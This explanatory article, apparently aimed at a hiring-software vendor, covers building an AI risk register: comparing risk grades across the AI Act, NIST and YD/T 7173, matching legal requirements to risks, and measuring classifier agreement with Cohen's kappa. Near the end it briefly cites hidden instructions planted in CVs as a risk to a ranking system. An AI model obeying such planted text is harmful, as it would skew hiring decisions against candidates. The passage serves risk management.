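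The grades can also measure harm to different victims. Under the AI Act, severity depends on harm to society. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) distinguishes this from an organisation's own exposure. The examples in YD/T 7173 mostly describe losses to organisations, so a vendor that followed them literally could grade the first row as low.

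Dhiman recommends recording each scheme's grade separately and never averaging the grades. This is sound advice, because nobody could act on an average of "high-risk", "low" and no grade at all. Each grade should be recorded with its scheme and what was graded, such as "AI Act: whole system, high-risk". As a check, the vendor can pick one row, imagine the fault completely fixed, and ask which grades would change. Grades that wouldn't change don't help the vendor decide what to fix first, so it should base that decision on its own estimates of likelihood and severity.

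### A matching category without a matching duty

All three jurisdictions recognise bias as a risk, but NIST only suggests actions against it, while the AI Act will require checks from December 2027. A single law can also mention many risks without setting requirements for them. AIR 2024 found 23 of its 45 risk groups in EU law, but only seven when it counted just the risks for which the AI Act sets mandatory requirements.

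Many duties also have no risk category that could lead a developer to them. Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, split the Act's rules for high-risk systems into 87 separate requirements and classified each one:

| Type of requirement | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses a risk source specific to AI | 27 (31%) | Training data must be representative |
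| Requires a process | 40 (46%) | The provider must run a risk management system |
| Requires a document | 20 (23%) | The instructions must give the provider's contact details |

A vendor that started only from its list of risks could satisfy the first group and overlook much of the other 60. All 18 requirements in the article on risk management fell into the second group, because the Act leaves providers to find the specific risks. The study also lists 40 sources of risk that the 27 requirements and some related ones imply. The hiring vendor could use this list to look for missing rows, such as one for "automation bias", people's tendency to trust a machine too much, which none of the four rows covers. The list is a minimum, so covering all 40 sources wouldn't show that the register is complete.

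To check for missing duties, the vendor should go through each requirement of a law and find the row, document or procedure that meets it. It should list any requirement without a match, along with an owner and a date. This check also catches the more serious mistake of citing an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which covers an organization's management system, as evidence that a particular product meets an accuracy requirement.

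### Two people classifying independently

Even careful people disagree about categories, so the vendor should have two of them classify the register separately before they discuss it. Suppose its full register has 60 risks, and each person decides which count as discrimination. Both include 12, both leave out 39, and they disagree about nine. They agree on 85% of the risks, but some of that agreement would happen by chance. If one person had picked 17 risks at random and the other 16, the same numbers they actually included, they would still have agreed on about 60%.

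Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) ≈ 0.62

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, values above 0.6 count as substantial agreement. Correcting for chance agreement matters most for rare categories. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), two annotators sorted 300 records of how organisations responded to AI incidents. For protections against conflicts of interest, they agreed on 97% of the records, but in nearly all of those neither had chosen the category. Both chose it for one record, the first annotator alone for two and the second alone for seven, which gave a kappa of 0.17.

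Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues had four people classify the 87 requirements, after practising on 21 of them and refining their instructions. Overall agreement was 0.69, measured by a version of kappa for several raters. For deciding whether a requirement addressed an AI-specific risk, one pair reached only 0.46. All four raters worked in AI engineering or research at the same institution, and the researchers warn that the raters' agreement shows consistency, not correctness. The hiring vendor would learn more by pairing an engineer with an employment lawyer. They will probably agree less than two engineers would, but two engineers could easily share the mistaken belief that discrimination requires intent.

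People may also find harms easier to classify than causes. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), two coders independently labelled 150 incidents involving children and AI. Their agreement was acceptable for the type of harm but only moderate for how the system had failed. If the same is true of hiring, the vendor should use the harm to decide whether two entries describe the same risk, and expect to revise the cause as engineers learn more.

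A kappa would be meaningless with only four rows, so the two people should go through their differences instead. Most will come from vague descriptions or unclear definitions, which they can rewrite. If the engineer still classifies the hidden instructions in CVs under cybersecurity and the lawyer still says they also make the ranking unfair, both may be right. The vendor should then keep both categories and check the duties attached to each.
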